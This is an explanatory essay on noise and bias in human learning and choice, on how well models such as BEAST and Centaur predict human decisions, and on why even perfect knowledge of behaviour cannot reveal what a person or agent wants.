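People could make fewer errors from noisy thinking if they noticed the noise and relied more on other information when their own judgement was unreliable. Herce Castañón, Moran and colleagues (2019) found in *Human noise blindness drives suboptimal cognitive inference* that people often fail to do this.

Participants looked at eight striped patches and judged whether their average tilt was clockwise or anticlockwise. The researchers made the task harder by either making the patches faint or varying their tilts more. Each change cut accuracy by about 12%. On half the trials, a cue indicated the correct answer with 75% reliability.

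When the patches were faint, participants sensibly relied more on the cue. When the tilts varied, they relied on it less than in the easy condition, although they made just as many mistakes as with faint patches. They were also overconfident when the tilts varied. In another experiment, participants could decline to answer and have a 75% chance of being marked correct. They did so less often with varied tilts than with faint patches, even though they were no more accurate.

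The researchers concluded that people allow for noise in what they see but not for noise they add themselves when they combine information. They suggest that this "noise blindness" could help explain base-rate neglect, because someone who doesn't know that her reading of the evidence is unreliable sees little need for the base rate. The experiments were purely visual, so we can only guess that the same thing happens in problems like the one about the cab and the witness. But noise blindness would matter a lot for errors that build up, since people rarely check an estimate they feel sure of.

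People also misread noise in the world around them. When Ruth has a bad meal at a good restaurant, she should barely lower her estimate of its quality if the kitchen just had an off night, but lower it a lot if a new chef has taken over. *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty* (Pulcu and Browning, 2025) tested whether people can tell these situations apart.

Seventy people chose between two shapes that carried wins and losses of up to £1. The average amount jumped every 9 to 15 trials in some 60-trial blocks and stayed the same in others. Separately, the random scatter around the average was either small (an SD of 5p) or large (35p). Large scatter and real jumps produced similar ranges of payoffs, so participants could tell them apart only by the order of the payoffs.

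Participants correctly learned faster when the average was jumping. But they didn't learn more slowly when the scatter was large, as an ideal learner would, and when the average was stable, they learned faster with large scatter than with small. Pulcu and Browning reproduced this behaviour by giving an ideal learner only a coarse sense of how much scatter there was, so that it often mistook scatter for change. They had tuned this model to the participants' choices, which gave it an unfair advantage. But it also helped explain changes in participants' pupil size, which they had measured in about half the group and hadn't used for the tuning. A reviewer noted that Pulcu and Browning hadn't shown that simpler learning models would do worse on the pupil data. In reply, they tested further models, none of which reproduced how participants adjusted their learning, though they accept that others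 might.

In earlier experiments, people did learn more slowly from noisy outcomes when the noise was labelled or obvious. So they seem to know how to respond to noise but have trouble recognising it. If Ruth mistakes off nights for new chefs and raises her learning rate from 0.3 to 0.6, the SD of her estimate rises from 5.9 to 7.3. Some researchers have proposed that anxious people are especially likely to make this mistake. *The relationship between anxious traits and learning about changes in stochasticity* describes one experiment behind this idea, in which anxious participants were quicker to switch after a bad outcome.

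People have at least one way to limit the build-up of errors. *Efficient stabilization of imprecise statistical inference through conditional belief updating*, by Drevet, Drugowitsch and Wyart, studied participants who sorted a sequence of noisy images into categories. They were right 77% of the time, against 87% for an ideal observer. The study found that they kept their beliefs steadier by updating only when an image seemed reliable enough. This wastes some information, but it also reduces the number of updates in which they can make an error.

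### Giving up too early

So far, Ruth has had a new meal to learn from no matter what she believes. In real life, she stops going to restaurants she thinks are bad, so she gets no more meals there to learn from. *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) calls this the *hot stove effect*, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, even a cold one.

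Suppose Ruth's usual restaurant is worth 40 points every time. A new one is worth 100 points on half of all nights and 0 on the others, so it averages 50 and is the better choice. She tries the new one first and keeps going there until its average so far drops below 40, then returns to her usual restaurant for good. She has a 50% chance of giving up on the new restaurant after the first meal and about a 75% chance of giving up on it eventually, even though she remembers and averages the meals correctly.

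A misleadingly good first experience does much less harm. If a restaurant that averages 30 points gives her an excellent first meal, she will go back, have some bad meals and correct her estimate. So people correct most of their overestimates but keep many of their underestimates. Denrell and March showed with simulations that this makes learners avoid risky and unfamiliar options, even when those options are at least as good as the alternatives.

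Ruth's mistake lasts because she gets no more evidence about the new restaurant, but it doesn't grow, because her estimate stays the same. If a friend tells her about a good meal there, or if she sees that it is always full, she can correct her estimate without going back. The effect should therefore be strongest for things people can learn only by trying, such as whether they would enjoy cooking.

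### Learning more from being right

People who see what they missed may still learn from it unevenly. In *Confirmation Bias in Human Reinforcement Learning*, Palminteri, Lefebvre and colleagues (2017) had participants learn by trial and error which symbols paid more. In one experiment, participants saw the outcomes of both the symbol they chose and the one they rejected. They learned more from good results for the chosen symbol and bad results for the rejected one, both of which suggested they had chosen well.

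This can create a preference out of nothing. Suppose two slot machines each pay out on half of all plays. Ruth always plays the left one but watches both. Her learning rate is 0.3 for outcomes that confirm her choice and 0.1 for those that don't. Her estimate, Q, of the left machine's chance of paying settles where the upward and downward pulls balance:

0.5 × 0.3 × (1 − Q) = 0.5 × 0.1 × Q

This gives Q = 0.75. By the same reasoning, her estimate for the right machine settles at 0.25. She now thinks her machine pays three times as often as the other, although they are identical and she has seen every outcome. More evidence will neither reduce this error nor increase it.

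The strength of the bias is uncertain. Sugawara and Katahira (2021), in *Dissociation Between Asymmetric Value Updating and Perseverance in Human Reinforcement Learning*, point out that someone who simply tends to repeat her choices can appear to learn unevenly, unless the model allows for both repetition and uneven learning.

Confirmation bias may also help people make better choices, even though it makes their beliefs less accurate. *A Normative Account of Confirmation Bias During Reinforcement Learning* (Lefebvre, Summerfield and Bogacz, 2022) found in simulations that biased learners often earned more than unbiased ones, especially when their choices were noisy. The biased learners tended to overrate good options and underrate bad ones, and this wider gap made them less likely to pick the wrong one by accident.

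### Coming to like what one chose

Choosing something may also change how much a person likes it, even without new evidence about it. Brehm (1956), in *Postdecision Changes in the Desirability of Alternatives*, asked women to rate household products such as toasters, then let each woman choose one of two products to keep. When the women rated the products again, they rated the chosen one higher than before and the rejected one lower. Psychologists repeated the experiment many times over the next 50 years.

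Chen and Risen (2010), in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, showed that this design would produce the same result even if nobody's preferences changed. Suppose Ruth rates each of two posters 6 out of 10, but her ratings are a bit noisy, and her true liking is 6.5 for one and 5.5 for the other. When she chooses between them, she picks the one she likes more nine times out of ten. If she rates them again, the poster she chose will average 6.4 and the other 5.6. This gap of 0.8 appears only because she usually chooses the poster she already preferred.

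They tested this by having some people rate everything twice before choosing. Ratings of the items people later chose still rose between the first rating and the second, and the choice could not have caused this because it hadn't happened yet. The classic experiments therefore can't show whether choosing changes preferences, or by how much.

Later researchers designed tests that avoid the problem Chen and Risen identified. Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan (2010), in *Do Decisions Shape Preference?*, told participants that they were choosing between two holiday destinations that flashed by too quickly to see. No destinations had appeared, so the choices could not reveal what participants liked. Participants still gave higher ratings afterwards to the destinations they believed they had chosen, but not to those a computer had chosen for them. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice Changes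 Preferences, Not Merely Reflects Them*, pooled about 40 tests that avoid the problem and found a moderate average effect.

Choosing probably changes preferences, but the classic experiments made the evidence look stronger than it is. Most of the tests involve options that people had rated about equally. They show that a choice can turn near-indifference into a mild preference, but not that it can make people like something they hate.

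### When it helps to be unpredictable

Noise can also correct mistakes. Suppose Ruth gave up on the new restaurant after one bad meal, but on one night in twenty she goes there anyway because she is distracted or her usual place is shut. On average, she will return after about three weeks. Half the time she will get a good meal, which raises the restaurant's average to 50 and makes it her favourite again.

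If people use randomness to explore, they should choose more randomly when they have more to gain from exploring. Wang and Wilson (2026), in *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions*, tested this with 65 students who played about 150 short games with two slot machines. In each game, the researchers dictated the first four plays, and the students then had either one free choice or six. Trying the less promising machine is more useful with six choices left, because students can use what they learn in later choices. When they had six free choices instead of one, students were more likely to start with the machine that had paid less in the first four plays.

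The researchers also tested whether this behaviour was random by presenting almost every game twice, several minutes apart, with the same four plays and the same payoffs. If a student picks the worse-looking machine in 20% of games purely at random, her two choices will differ in 2 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 32%, of pairs. If something about the game determines her choice, they will never differ. The students fell between these extremes.

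Wang and Wilson estimated that features of the game accounted for at least 14% of the apparent noise, with an uncertainty range of about 5 to 29%. Up to 86% may therefore be random, but the true share could be lower because a student's choice might depend on where she was looking or what happened in the previous game. Their method also tended to underestimate the non-random share in tests on simulated data.

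Both parts grew by about the same proportion when students had more choices left. One explanation is that students paid less attention to the payoffs when exploring was useful. In the noisy-rational model, this would be the same as lowering β.

This seems to conflict with the finding by Findling and colleagues that most seemingly irrational choices come from learning noise. But some noise may be unavoidable because thinking is imprecise, and people may add more when it is useful. Noise can also help without anyone intending it to. *Imprecise Neural Computations as a Source of Adaptive Behaviour in Volatile Environments* (Findling, Chopin and Koechlin, 2021) found that a simple learner with noisy updates could cope with changing conditions about as well as one that tracked how fast they were changing. *Computation noise promotes zero-shot adaptation to uncertainty during decision-making* (Findling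 and Wyart, 2024) found that moderate noise also helped artificial neural networks handle kinds of uncertainty that were absent from their training.

Sanborn and colleagues propose that the mind uses randomness to search through possible explanations, with each guess starting from the last one. This would explain why people's successive estimates resemble each other more than they would if their errors were independent. But learning noise, drifting attention or a mixture of the two could produce the same resemblance.

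### When loops amplify errors

A small change to the learning rule shows what decides whether errors grow. Let x be the error in Ruth's estimate. New evidence removes a fraction a of it at each step. Suppose that a feedback loop also adds back a fraction k, because overrating an option leads her to do things that make her rate it even higher. Then

x(t+1) = (1 − a + k) × x(t) + new random errors

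If k is smaller than a, old errors fade. With the earlier numbers, a k of 0.1 raises the long-run SD of Ruth's estimate from 5.9 to 7.1, and a k of 0.2 raises it to 9.7. If k reaches 0.3, the feedback loop adds error at least as fast as evidence removes it, and the error can grow until something outside the rule stops it.

The hot stove effect reduces *a* to zero for options that a person avoids, so her error about them neither grows nor fades. Confirmation bias weakens the correction only when the evidence goes against her choice, so her estimate drifts to a wrong value and stays there. Coming to like what one chose is the clearest case of a positive *k*, but each choice seems to add only a little, and the effect probably shrinks once a preference is clear. None of these three effects has to produce an error that grows without limit.

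Frequent evidence that doesn't depend on a person's choices reduces all these errors, as do forgetting and occasional random choices. Errors should therefore last longest where people choose rarely, see only the results of what they chose, and have little reason to try anything else. Choosing a career fits this description much better than choosing a restaurant. Other people, or an app that learns from someone's choices and decides what to show her, can also strengthen or weaken the feedback loop. But most of the experiments last about an hour, and researchers know very little about the size of k over months or years of ordinary life.

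## How well can human choices be predicted?

Suppose Ruth picks the Italian restaurant over the Thai one on 75% of Fridays, and a forecaster has no information about which Fridays those will be. He does best by guessing "Italian" every week, and he will be right 75% of the time. This limit is a *noise ceiling*, the best score any predictor could reach given how much the behaviour itself varies.

Accuracy takes no account of how confident a forecast was, so researchers often use *log loss* instead. They take the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened, drop the minus sign, and average over all his forecasts. Lower scores are better, and the unit is the nat. A forecaster who gives Italian a 75% chance every week scores

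−(0.75 × ln 0.75 + 0.25 × ln 0.25) = 0.56

Someone who always says 50% scores 0.69. Someone who is 99% sure of Italian every week scores 1.16, although he predicts the same restaurant as the first forecaster. Nobody who knows only which restaurants are on offer can average below 0.56 in the long run.

Ruth's last choice predicts her next one less accurately than the forecaster does. Her choices on any two Fridays match with probability 0.75² + 0.25², or 62.5%. So a good model may predict people more accurately than their own earlier answers do, even if they often contradict themselves when they answer the same question twice.

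We can also roughly estimate the ceiling on prediction accuracy from how often people repeat their answers. According to the review by Sanborn and colleagues, people reverse about a quarter of their choices between gambles of similar value when asked again, so their two answers agree about 75% of the time. If every choice is equally noisy, people pick their favourite about 85% of the time, so the ceiling is also about 85%. But if half the choices are certain and the other half are coin flips, the answers still agree 75% of the time, and the ceiling is only 75%.

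The ceiling on accuracy also depends on what the forecaster can see. If Ruth goes to the Thai place whenever a certain friend is in town, a forecaster who has the friend's diary can beat 75%. Learning noise is harder to predict because it arises in her head, where nobody can observe it before she chooses.

### Why groups are easier than individuals

If 1,000 people each independently choose Italian with probability 0.75, the share who do so on a given Friday has a standard deviation of √(0.75 × 0.25 / 1,000), or 1.4 percentage points. A forecast of 75% will nearly always be within 3 percentage points of the actual share, even though a forecaster who predicts Italian for every person will be wrong for about 250 of them.

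This works because the individual variations mostly cancel out. They won't cancel out if something affects everyone at once, such as a reviewer claiming that the Italian restaurant has rats. A bias that everyone shares doesn't harm the forecast, as long as the bias stays the same.

An accurate forecast for a group shows little about how predictable its members are. Suppose a forecaster correctly predicts that 75% of 1,000 diners will choose Italian food over Thai. If 750 of them always choose Italian and 250 always choose Thai, a forecaster who learned each person's habit could predict every choice. If each diner instead has a 75% chance of choosing Italian, learning about individuals wouldn't improve the predictions. Most of the best-known results on predicting choices are about shares of a group, so they don't show which case applies.

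### Forecasting choices between gambles

Researchers have tested prediction very thoroughly on gambles, because a few numbers describe a gamble completely. Most people would refuse to toss a coin to win or lose $100, even though tossing and refusing have the same *expected value* (the sum of each payoff times its probability). *Prospect theory*, which Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979, explains this preference by assuming that losses count for more than gains of the same size. If losses count double, the coin toss is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 200, or −50. The theory also assumes that people distort probabilities, typically giving too much weight to small ones.

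Explaining past choices is easier than forecasting new ones. In 2015 the psychologist Ido Erev and colleagues held a forecasting competition based on experiments in which participants chose 25 times between each pair of gambles. After the first five choices, participants also saw what the rejected gamble would have paid. Competitors received data on some pairs and had to predict the share of people choosing each gamble in others.

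*Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues, 2019) compares the results with those of later methods on the same problems. The score is the average squared gap between predicted and actual shares, and its square root gives the size of a typical miss.

| Method | Squared error | Typical miss (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Best standard machine learning, given only the gambles | 0.0552 | 23 |
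| BEAST, a psychological model | 0.0099 | 10 |
| Competition winner, a modified BEAST | 0.0088 | 9 |
| Machine learning given BEAST's components and predictions | 0.0070 | 8 |
| Neural network trained first on BEAST's predictions | 0.0053 | 7 |

BEAST stands for "best estimate and sampling tools". In this model, a person compares the expected values of the gambles and also imagines some possible outcomes, often in a biased way. She may picture the worst outcome, treat all outcomes as equally likely, or look for the gamble she is less likely to regret. No version of prospect theory reached the top ten.

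The machine learning methods did badly on their own because they had only about 300 data points. That is too few for a general method to reliably learn that people multiply payoffs by probabilities, let alone how they depart from doing so. BEAST had this built in, so machine learning could use the small dataset to correct BEAST's remaining mistakes.

*Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) describes a second competition, held in 2018, that supported this explanation. Competitors submitted 20 models to predict choices in 60 new problems. The winner combined machine learning with BEAST. A purely psychological model came second and was not significantly worse, while the only entry that used no psychological theory came 16th. The winner's predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with BEAST's, so machine learning mostly made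 small adjustments.

Plonsky and colleagues also give a more intuitive score, the equivalent number of observations. This is how many people we would need to watch before their average choice predicted the next person's behaviour better than the model did. If 75% of people choose A, the average of n people's single choices has a squared error of 0.1875/n, so a model whose prediction is off by 10 percentage points scores about 19. The winner scored 24 and the entry without theory scored 15.

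They then compared BEAST with prospect theory on choices people made before getting any feedback, the kind prospect theory was meant to explain. BEAST's predictions were as accurate as an estimate based on 15 people's choices, and prospect theory's were as accurate as one based on 7. The comparison slightly favours BEAST because its parameters came from a larger set of problems, but the gap is wide.

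Allowing for noise made an even bigger difference. A version of prospect theory in which everyone always takes the better gamble had a squared error of 0.141. Letting people sometimes choose the other one reduced this to 0.020. A rule that always picks the gamble with the higher expected value also forecasts that either everyone or nobody will choose a gamble. That is a bad forecast when the true share is 70%, even if it gets the majority right.

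### What more data changed

Bourgin and colleagues trained a neural network to draw on a theory without being restricted to it. They generated about 100,000 new gamble problems, used BEAST to predict the choices, and trained the network to reproduce those predictions. They then trained it further on real choices, making only small adjustments so that it kept most of what it had learned.

They also collected a much larger dataset, choices13k, with 242,879 human judgements on 13,006 gamble problems. When trained on about 100 of these problems, a network pretrained on BEAST had a squared error of 0.016, against 0.039 for one without pretraining. With about 10,400 problems, the errors were 0.00945 and 0.00947. So theory is most useful as a substitute for data, and this network barely benefited from it once there was enough data.

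The best network's predictions on choices13k were still typically off by nearly 10 percentage points. Some of that error is due to chance, because only about 16 people faced each problem. Suppose the true share choosing an option is 75%. If each person always makes the same choice when a problem is repeated, even a forecaster who knows the true share would have an average squared error of 0.012. If each person instead makes five independent choices, that error would be 0.002. The best network's error lies between these two figures, so its accuracy could be close to the best achievable or well short of it.

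Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, used the same data to find out what existing theories were missing. They used a neural network to find the best-fitting payoff and probability curves for prospect theory. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*, report a squared error of 0.0204 for this version. Mixture of Theories, a model in which the way people weigh payoffs and probabilities can change from problem to problem, had an error of 0.0113.

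Prospect theory therefore fell short mainly because it applied the same curves to every gamble. People seem to evaluate a payoff differently depending on what else is on offer. This context effect is systematic, but it looks like noise to a forecaster using fixed curves.

Language models can make similar predictions from a written description of the gambles. Zhu and colleagues trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter model to do this and got errors of 0.0144 to 0.0155. One version also wrote out its reasoning before each prediction and was about as accurate as the versions that didn't.

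### Centaur

The models described so far predict only choices between gambles. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduced Centaur, a model meant to predict choices in a much wider range of experiments. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters, on Psych-101, a collection of over 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. They wrote out each person's session as text, including the instructions, what the person saw and chose, and what happened. The model learned to predict each choice from all the text before it.

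Centaur's developers trained it on about 90% of the data and tested it on people who were not in that portion. It generally predicted their choices better than models that psychologists had built for the particular experiments. In one of these experiments, players choose a rocket that usually flies to a particular planet, then choose an alien there who may have treasure. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) reports that Centaur had a log loss of 0.51 on this game, against 0.58 for a specialised model. This is roughly equivalent to giving the actual choice a probability of 60% rather than 56%. Centaur also kept its advantage when its developers replaced the rockets with magic carpets.

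The strongest objections are to the suggestion that Centaur is a step towards a theory of the mind. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, point out that it proposes no mental process. A serious theory of memory rules out, for example, memories that get easier to recall the longer we leave them. Centaur could presumably learn to predict people with such memories just as well, so its success tells us little about why real people's memories don't work that way. Da Pelo and colleagues similarly argue that very different mechanisms can produce the same choices.

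These objections matter less to someone who only wants forecasts. But Orr and colleagues also noted that nobody had measured how much people vary on these tasks, and without that measurement we can't tell how impressive Centaur's scores are. They suspected that a far smaller model might do as well.

Centaur may also be merely continuing patterns in people's earlier choices, without using information about the experiment. If someone has pressed the left button nine times in a row, it is easy to guess the tenth press without knowing what the button does. Two studies in 2025, each covering only four experiments, reported that Centaur kept much of its accuracy when researchers removed the instructions or left only the previous choices.

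### Small models and the noise ceiling

*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) tested both suspicions by fine-tuning 14 language models on Psych-101, the largest with 14 billion parameters. A model with 0.6 billion parameters, less than a hundredth of Centaur's size, reached an average log loss of 0.513 on new people in the same experiments, slightly better than the 0.524 of the paper's reproduction of Centaur. The small model had an advantage because fine-tuning could adjust more of it, but Orr and colleagues were still right about size.

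The researchers then removed information from the text in 27 experiments and measured how much of the models' improvement over chance remained. Without the instructions, the models kept 84% of that improvement. When the researchers replaced what people had seen and won with vague phrases such as "some points", the models did slightly worse than chance. So the models were using the content of the experiments, and earlier choices alone were not enough to predict better than chance.

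The size of the drop is harder to interpret. A model that only lacked information could still score at chance by guessing, so a score below chance suggests that the altered text also confused the models, which had never seen anything like it. A fairer test would train new models on the altered text. The researchers measured the drop in their own small models, so it is only indirect evidence about Centaur.

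Oh and Gobet suggest using such models to estimate noise ceilings. Among the eight models they could compare most fairly, log loss on familiar experiments ranged only from 0.509 to 0.537, although the largest had more than 20 times as many parameters as the smallest. Each addition of people to the training data also helped less than the one before. If very different models all stop improving at about the same score, that score may be close to the limit of how well the choices can be predicted.

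A psychologist could find the weak points of a theory by comparing its predictions with the network's. If only the theory predicts an experiment badly, it has missed a pattern. If both do, people's choices in that experiment may be noisy.

However, a model with a log loss of 0.51 shows only that people are at least that predictable, and they could be more so. All these models used similar architectures, the same data and the same kind of training, so they may all miss the same patterns, as Oh and Gobet acknowledge. Asking people the same questions twice would be a more direct check, if they don't remember their first answers.

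### Noise that varies in a predictable way

The noisy-rational model usually uses a single β for all of a person's choices, which assumes that she is equally error-prone in all of them. In *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024) found that the noise in people's choices depends on how hard the problem is.

The study included 93,460 choices in 2,416 simple games. Each of two players picked one of two options, and the two picks together determined what each player earned. Participants played each game once, against a stranger, and didn't learn the results until the end.

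The researchers scored each theory on a scale where 0% is random guessing and 100% is the accuracy of a neural network trained on the same choices. The standard theory from economics scored 24%. It predicts a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of choices from which neither player would gain by switching alone. A theory in which players think only one step ahead, dislike risk and choose noisily scored 82%. Letting the amount of noise and the players' reasoning about each other vary from game to game raised the score to 97%.

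Suppose one option is worth 5 points more than the other. With β = 0.4, a player takes the better option 88% of the time. In a harder game with β = 0.1, she takes it only 62% of the time. A forecaster can't remove the extra noise in the harder game, but if he knows the game is harder, he can forecast less confidently and avoid the large penalty for being confidently wrong.

The researchers turned this into a complexity index, which they can calculate from a game's payoffs before anyone plays it. Games score higher if they take more steps of reasoning, involve difficult trade-offs, or have payoffs that vary widely or differ a lot between the players. They tested the index on 500 new games with about 1,000 new people. In games with a higher index, people's choices depended less on which option was better. People also took longer to choose (a correlation of only 0.23) and were less sure they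 had chosen well (only 0.24), so the index misses most of what makes a game feel hard.

Nobody played the same game twice, so part of this noise may come from differences between people who would each have repeated their own choice. Even so, much of what a simple model treats as random follows a pattern.

### Where prediction gets harder

Predictions are much less reliable in unfamiliar situations. When Oh and Gobet tested their models on 18 experiments that were not in the training data, the log losses of the eight comparable models ranged from 0.79 to 1.03, and larger models did clearly better. Only 3 of the 14 fine-tuned models beat the best model without fine-tuning, whereas all 14 had beaten it on familiar experiments. These models can give a useful ceiling for the kinds of experiment they have seen, but not for new kinds.

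General-purpose language models have a similar problem. *SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 45 of them could predict groups of people's answers to questions from 20 datasets, including choices13k and several large opinion surveys. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 41 on a scale where 0 is no better than assuming that every answer is equally popular and 100 is a perfect match. Training models to follow instructions improved their predictions on questions where most people agree but worsened them where opinion is divided. The models date from early 2025 or before, and scores rose steadily with model size, so current models probably do better.

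If Ruth's choices are independent, a forecaster who correctly predicts her choice on 75% of Fridays has only a 6% chance of getting ten in a row right. He can do much better by forecasting a total, because the number of Italian meals in 100 Fridays will usually be between 66 and 84.

But adding up choices helps much less if early luck affects later choices. In the hot stove example, Ruth's first few meals largely decided whether she gave up on the new restaurant. A forecaster could predict how many people like her would give up, but not whether she would be one of them. Centaur's main test avoids this problem because the model sees each person's actual earlier choices and predicts only the next one.

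We also know less about individuals than we might expect from the size of the datasets. Nobody in Psych-101 appears in more than one experiment. A model can detect during a session that someone avoids risks, but researchers can't use these data to find out whether she does the same in other situations. They would need data from many people who each took part in many different experiments.

### What past behaviour cannot settle

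More data of the same kind would not solve all these problems. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proved that even perfect knowledge of how an agent behaves in familiar conditions is sometimes not enough to determine how it will behave in new ones. The paper's theorems are about AI agents that always choose what they believe is best and have correct beliefs about familiar conditions.

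In their example, an AI system chooses between treatments A and B for patients of five equally common types. Two types naturally have high blood pressure, and three don't. Treatment A works for both types with high blood pressure, and B works for only one of them. Among the other three types, each treatment works for one. The system chooses A because it helps three of the five types, while B helps two.

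Now suppose that all patients start taking a second drug that gives them high blood pressure. Three types of patient didn't have it before, and nobody has seen how the treatments work in them now that they do. If the system believes that A would work for two of those types and B for none, it expects A to help four types in total and B one, so it keeps choosing A. If it believes that B would work for all three and A for none, it expects B to help four types in total and A two, so it switches to B. Both sets of beliefs fit everything the system has done so far, so we can't tell from any amount of past data which treatment it will choose.

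Past behaviour is more informative if the new condition was already common. In this example, if high blood pressure had occurred naturally in more than two thirds of earlier patients, with the same success rates, A would be the better choice whatever the system believed about the other patients. But if we know only that something about the patients will change, we cannot use past behaviour to rule out any choice.

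People don't satisfy the assumptions of these theorems, since they choose noisily and often have wrong beliefs about familiar things. That generally makes them harder to predict from behaviour alone. But the theorems allow for every belief that fits the data, however strange, and we can usually rule out many of those for people. We can also ask people what they expect to happen. Someone with ten years of Ruth's bank statements couldn't be sure how she would spend her money after moving to a town with no restaurants, but could guess better after asking her whether she goes out for the food or to see her friends.

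## Does predicting someone's behaviour reveal what they want?

Imagine a forecaster who knows what Ruth would do in every situation she could face, so he has no trouble with noise, small datasets or unfamiliar conditions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) concluded in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that even he couldn't work out what she wants without assuming something about the mistakes she makes.

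They treat behaviour as the product of two things, a person's reward function and her *planner*. The planner is the process, with all its errors, that turns the reward function into a policy. A perfect planner would find the policy that earns the most reward, while a human one forgets things, misjudges evidence and gives in to temptation. If R is the reward function, p the planner and π the policy, then

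p(R) = π

The forecaster knows π and has to find p and R. This is a bit like knowing that two numbers multiply to 12 and having to name them.

### Three ways to explain a doughnut

Every morning Ruth passes a bakery and a fruit stall and buys a doughnut. Suppose someone claims that she hates doughnuts and loves apples. The forecaster can't refute this claim, because it fits her behaviour when combined with a planner that produces the policy Ruth actually follows, whatever reward function it receives. Given a reward function that represents hating doughnuts and loving apples, this planner still produces a policy of buying a doughnut every morning.

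The same construction works for any other reward function. This proves Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem, which is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns the reward function into the policy. They call the proof trivial, but the theorem means that even complete knowledge of what a person does cannot, on its own, rule out any account of what she wants.

They also describe three explanations, which they call *degenerate*, that fit everything Ruth does.

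| Explanation | Planner | Reward function | Advice to someone who wants to help her |
|---|---|---|---|
| She has fixed habits and no values | Follows her actual policy, whatever the reward function | 0 for everything | It makes no difference what she eats |
| She wants whatever she does | Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for what she does in each situation, 0 for anything else | Buy her doughnuts |
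| She wants the opposite of whatever she does | Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for what she does in each situation, 0 for anything else | Keep her away from doughnuts |

All three predict Ruth's behaviour perfectly, so a better forecast can't help anyone choose between them.

Researchers already knew of two other reasons why behaviour doesn't pin down a reward function. The first is harmless, since doubling all of Ruth's values or adding 10 to each doesn't change how she ranks anything. The second is seeing too few situations. Someone who has only watched Ruth choose between doughnuts and apples can't tell how she feels about toast. If she always chose optimally, watching her in a wide enough range of situations would fix this. But it wouldn't fix the problem in the table, because the forecaster has already seen every situation there is.

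### What a wrong guess could cost

Suppose a helper chooses Ruth's breakfast for ten days. Each day she values one of two options at 1 and the other at −1, and he doesn't know which is which. Her total is 10 if he always picks the better option and −10 if he always picks the worse one. Researchers call the gap between the best possible total and the actual one *regret*, so the largest possible regret here is 20.

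The helper can limit the regret by tossing a coin each morning. Ruth then gets 0 on average, and the regret is 10. No method can guarantee a lower regret. Reversing the sign of every reward also reverses the sign of each plan's total. A plan's regrets under the original and reversed rewards therefore add up to the gap between the best and worst plans' totals, which is 20, so at least one of the regrets must be 10 or more.

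This is the *half-maximal regret* bound. Tom Everitt and colleagues had proved it for machines that receive a corrupted reward signal, and Armstrong and Mindermann applied it to people whose errors could take any form. It means that a helper who knows everything about Ruth's behaviour, but nothing about how it relates to what she wants, can't guarantee doing better than by flipping a coin.

The bound describes the worst case, and hardly anyone would be as ignorant as this helper. If he were 95% sure that Ruth wanted the doughnuts she buys, he could buy them every day and expect a regret of only 1. But that confidence would have to come from something other than her behaviour.

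### Why simpler explanations don't settle it

Scientists face a similar problem when they fit a curve to measurements. Infinitely many curves fit, and scientists usually choose the simplest, a rule known as *Occam's razor*. A planner that ignores everything and reproduces Ruth's whole policy looks like a cheat, so we might expect Occam's razor to rule it out.

Armstrong and Mindermann showed that predicting someone's behaviour doesn't reveal what they want. They measured the simplicity of an explanation by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Suppose the shortest program for Ruth's policy is a million bits long, and a line of code takes about 100 bits.

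No explanation of her behaviour, meaning a planner and a reward function, can be much shorter than the shortest program for her policy. Adding one line that applies the planner to the reward function turns the explanation into a program for the policy. If the explanation had fewer than 999,900 bits, that program would be shorter than the shortest one, which is impossible.

The habit explanation is also barely longer than the policy. It consists of the policy, an instruction to ignore the reward function, and a reward function of zero, which together might come to 1,000,100 bits. The other two degenerate explanations need the policy, a rule that scores each action by whether it matches the policy, and a rule that picks the action with the highest or lowest score. All three are therefore about as short as an explanation can be.

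Reversing an explanation also adds almost no complexity. If the forecaster had the correct account of Ruth, he could change the sign of every value in her reward function and have her planner treat each reward as if it had the opposite sign. The two changes would cancel, so the account would predict the same behaviour. The reversed planner would be about as simple as the original, since in most programming languages finding the smallest number in a list takes as much code as finding the largest. So even if simplicity led the forecaster to the correct explanation, it would give him no good reason to prefer it to one in which Ruth wants the opposite.

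Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the correct explanation is much longer than the degenerate ones. They count an explanation as correct, or "reasonable", if it agrees with human judgements about when people are being rational. Such an explanation has to include how far Ruth falls short of her own goals in every situation. If an irrelevant number raises the price she would pay for a bottle of wine, it has to include the size of the effect and the reason the effect is larger for chocolate. The degenerate explanations need none of this detail, because two of them assume she never makes a mistake and the third assumes she always does.

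They argue that the policy does not contain this extra information, because people who see the same behaviour disagree about it. Americans and Indians explain the same actions in systematically different ways. People also disagree about the rational answer to the Allais paradox, a puzzle about gambles, and some change their minds after hearing an argument for one side.

### How far does the proof reach?

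The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Someone could invent a language in which the correct explanation of Ruth's behaviour is the single digit 0 and every other explanation is very long. Occam's razor would then favour the correct explanation, but only because the inventor already knew it. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that a few basic operations, such as applying a planner or changing a sign, have short programs.

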